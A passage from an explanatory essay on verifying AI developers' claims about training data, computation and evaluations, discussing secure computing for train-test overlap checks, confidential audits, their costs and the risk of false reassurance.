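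Claims about training are much harder to prove. Harrow could publish a string for its training data, which would stop it from quietly substituting a cleaner dataset after a lawsuit. The string wouldn't show that Harrow had trained the model on that data, or that it had used nothing else. An auditor might test this by repeating a randomly chosen stretch of training from a saved copy of the partly trained model and checking whether the result matched the next saved copy. The workshop's participants left proof of claims about training, such as the amount of computation used, to future research. Sensors that record a data centre's power consumption might help verify that amount, but they give only a rough picture of what its chips are doing.

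Train-test overlap may be a more promising candidate for verification. A secure computing environment could hold Harrow's training data and an evaluator's secret questions, search the data for the questions, and release only the percentage that matched, so neither side would see the other's material. Brundage and colleagues report that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried software for mutually private evaluations, though only on small systems that customers don't use.

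*Don't Trust the Process* warns that such methods depend on unexamined assumptions about how to reduce a complicated reality to something a computer can verify. Even a perfect proof that Harrow's model scored 90% on a safety test would not show that the test measured safety. A company could also choose to prove the facts that are easiest to prove and draw attention away from the rest.

### Costs, secrecy and false reassurance

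Companies that consider their data or computing figures trade secrets have a weaker case against confidential audits than against publication. Businesses already show sensitive records to financial auditors and potential buyers. An AI auditor could likewise work on the company's premises or on monitored devices that the company provides, under a contract with penalties for leaks. Some risk remains because each additional person with access to a model's weights is someone through whom they could be stolen, and an auditor who works for several rivals may pass knowledge from one to another.

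Confidential checks also keep information from the public. If an auditor certifies that Harrow's vague description of its data is accurate, an author still doesn't know whether Harrow used her book. The documentation that the AI Office holds has the same drawback, because journalists and researchers can't see the files they would need to check the regulator's work. Confidential checks are a good substitute for publication when the detail itself is dangerous, such as a method for making a virus more harmful, but a poor one when people outside the company need the detail to protect their own interests.

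Audits would be a heavier expense for some developers than others. An AAL-1 audit would cost 3–6% of the $10 million that IBM reported spending on its flagship model, and at least as much as the $294,000 in computing that DeepSeek used to turn V3 into R1. Requiring every developer to buy one could push out small companies and research groups while having little effect on Google. Brundage and colleagues recommend audits only for developers within about a year of the most capable models, and design them mainly for companies that don't release their weights. A small developer that publishes its weights, code and data already lets outsiders check many of its claims without an audit.

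An audit can also make a company look more trustworthy than the evidence justifies. The public has long expected financial audits to rule out fraud, although auditors promise much less. An AI company could pass a three-week AAL-1 test of one system and advertise itself as "independently audited". The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, supports outside assessment "where appropriate", which leaves its members considerable room to decide when assessment is appropriate.

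Brundage and colleagues want each audit report to state its scope, its assurance level and the reasoning behind its conclusions. They also propose a body that would oversee auditors and could withdraw accreditation from those who do poor work. This would make careless approval riskier for auditors, but the body would need its own access to the evidence, because outsiders can find a well-written audit report as hard to check as a company's well-written answer to the Foundation Model Transparency Index.
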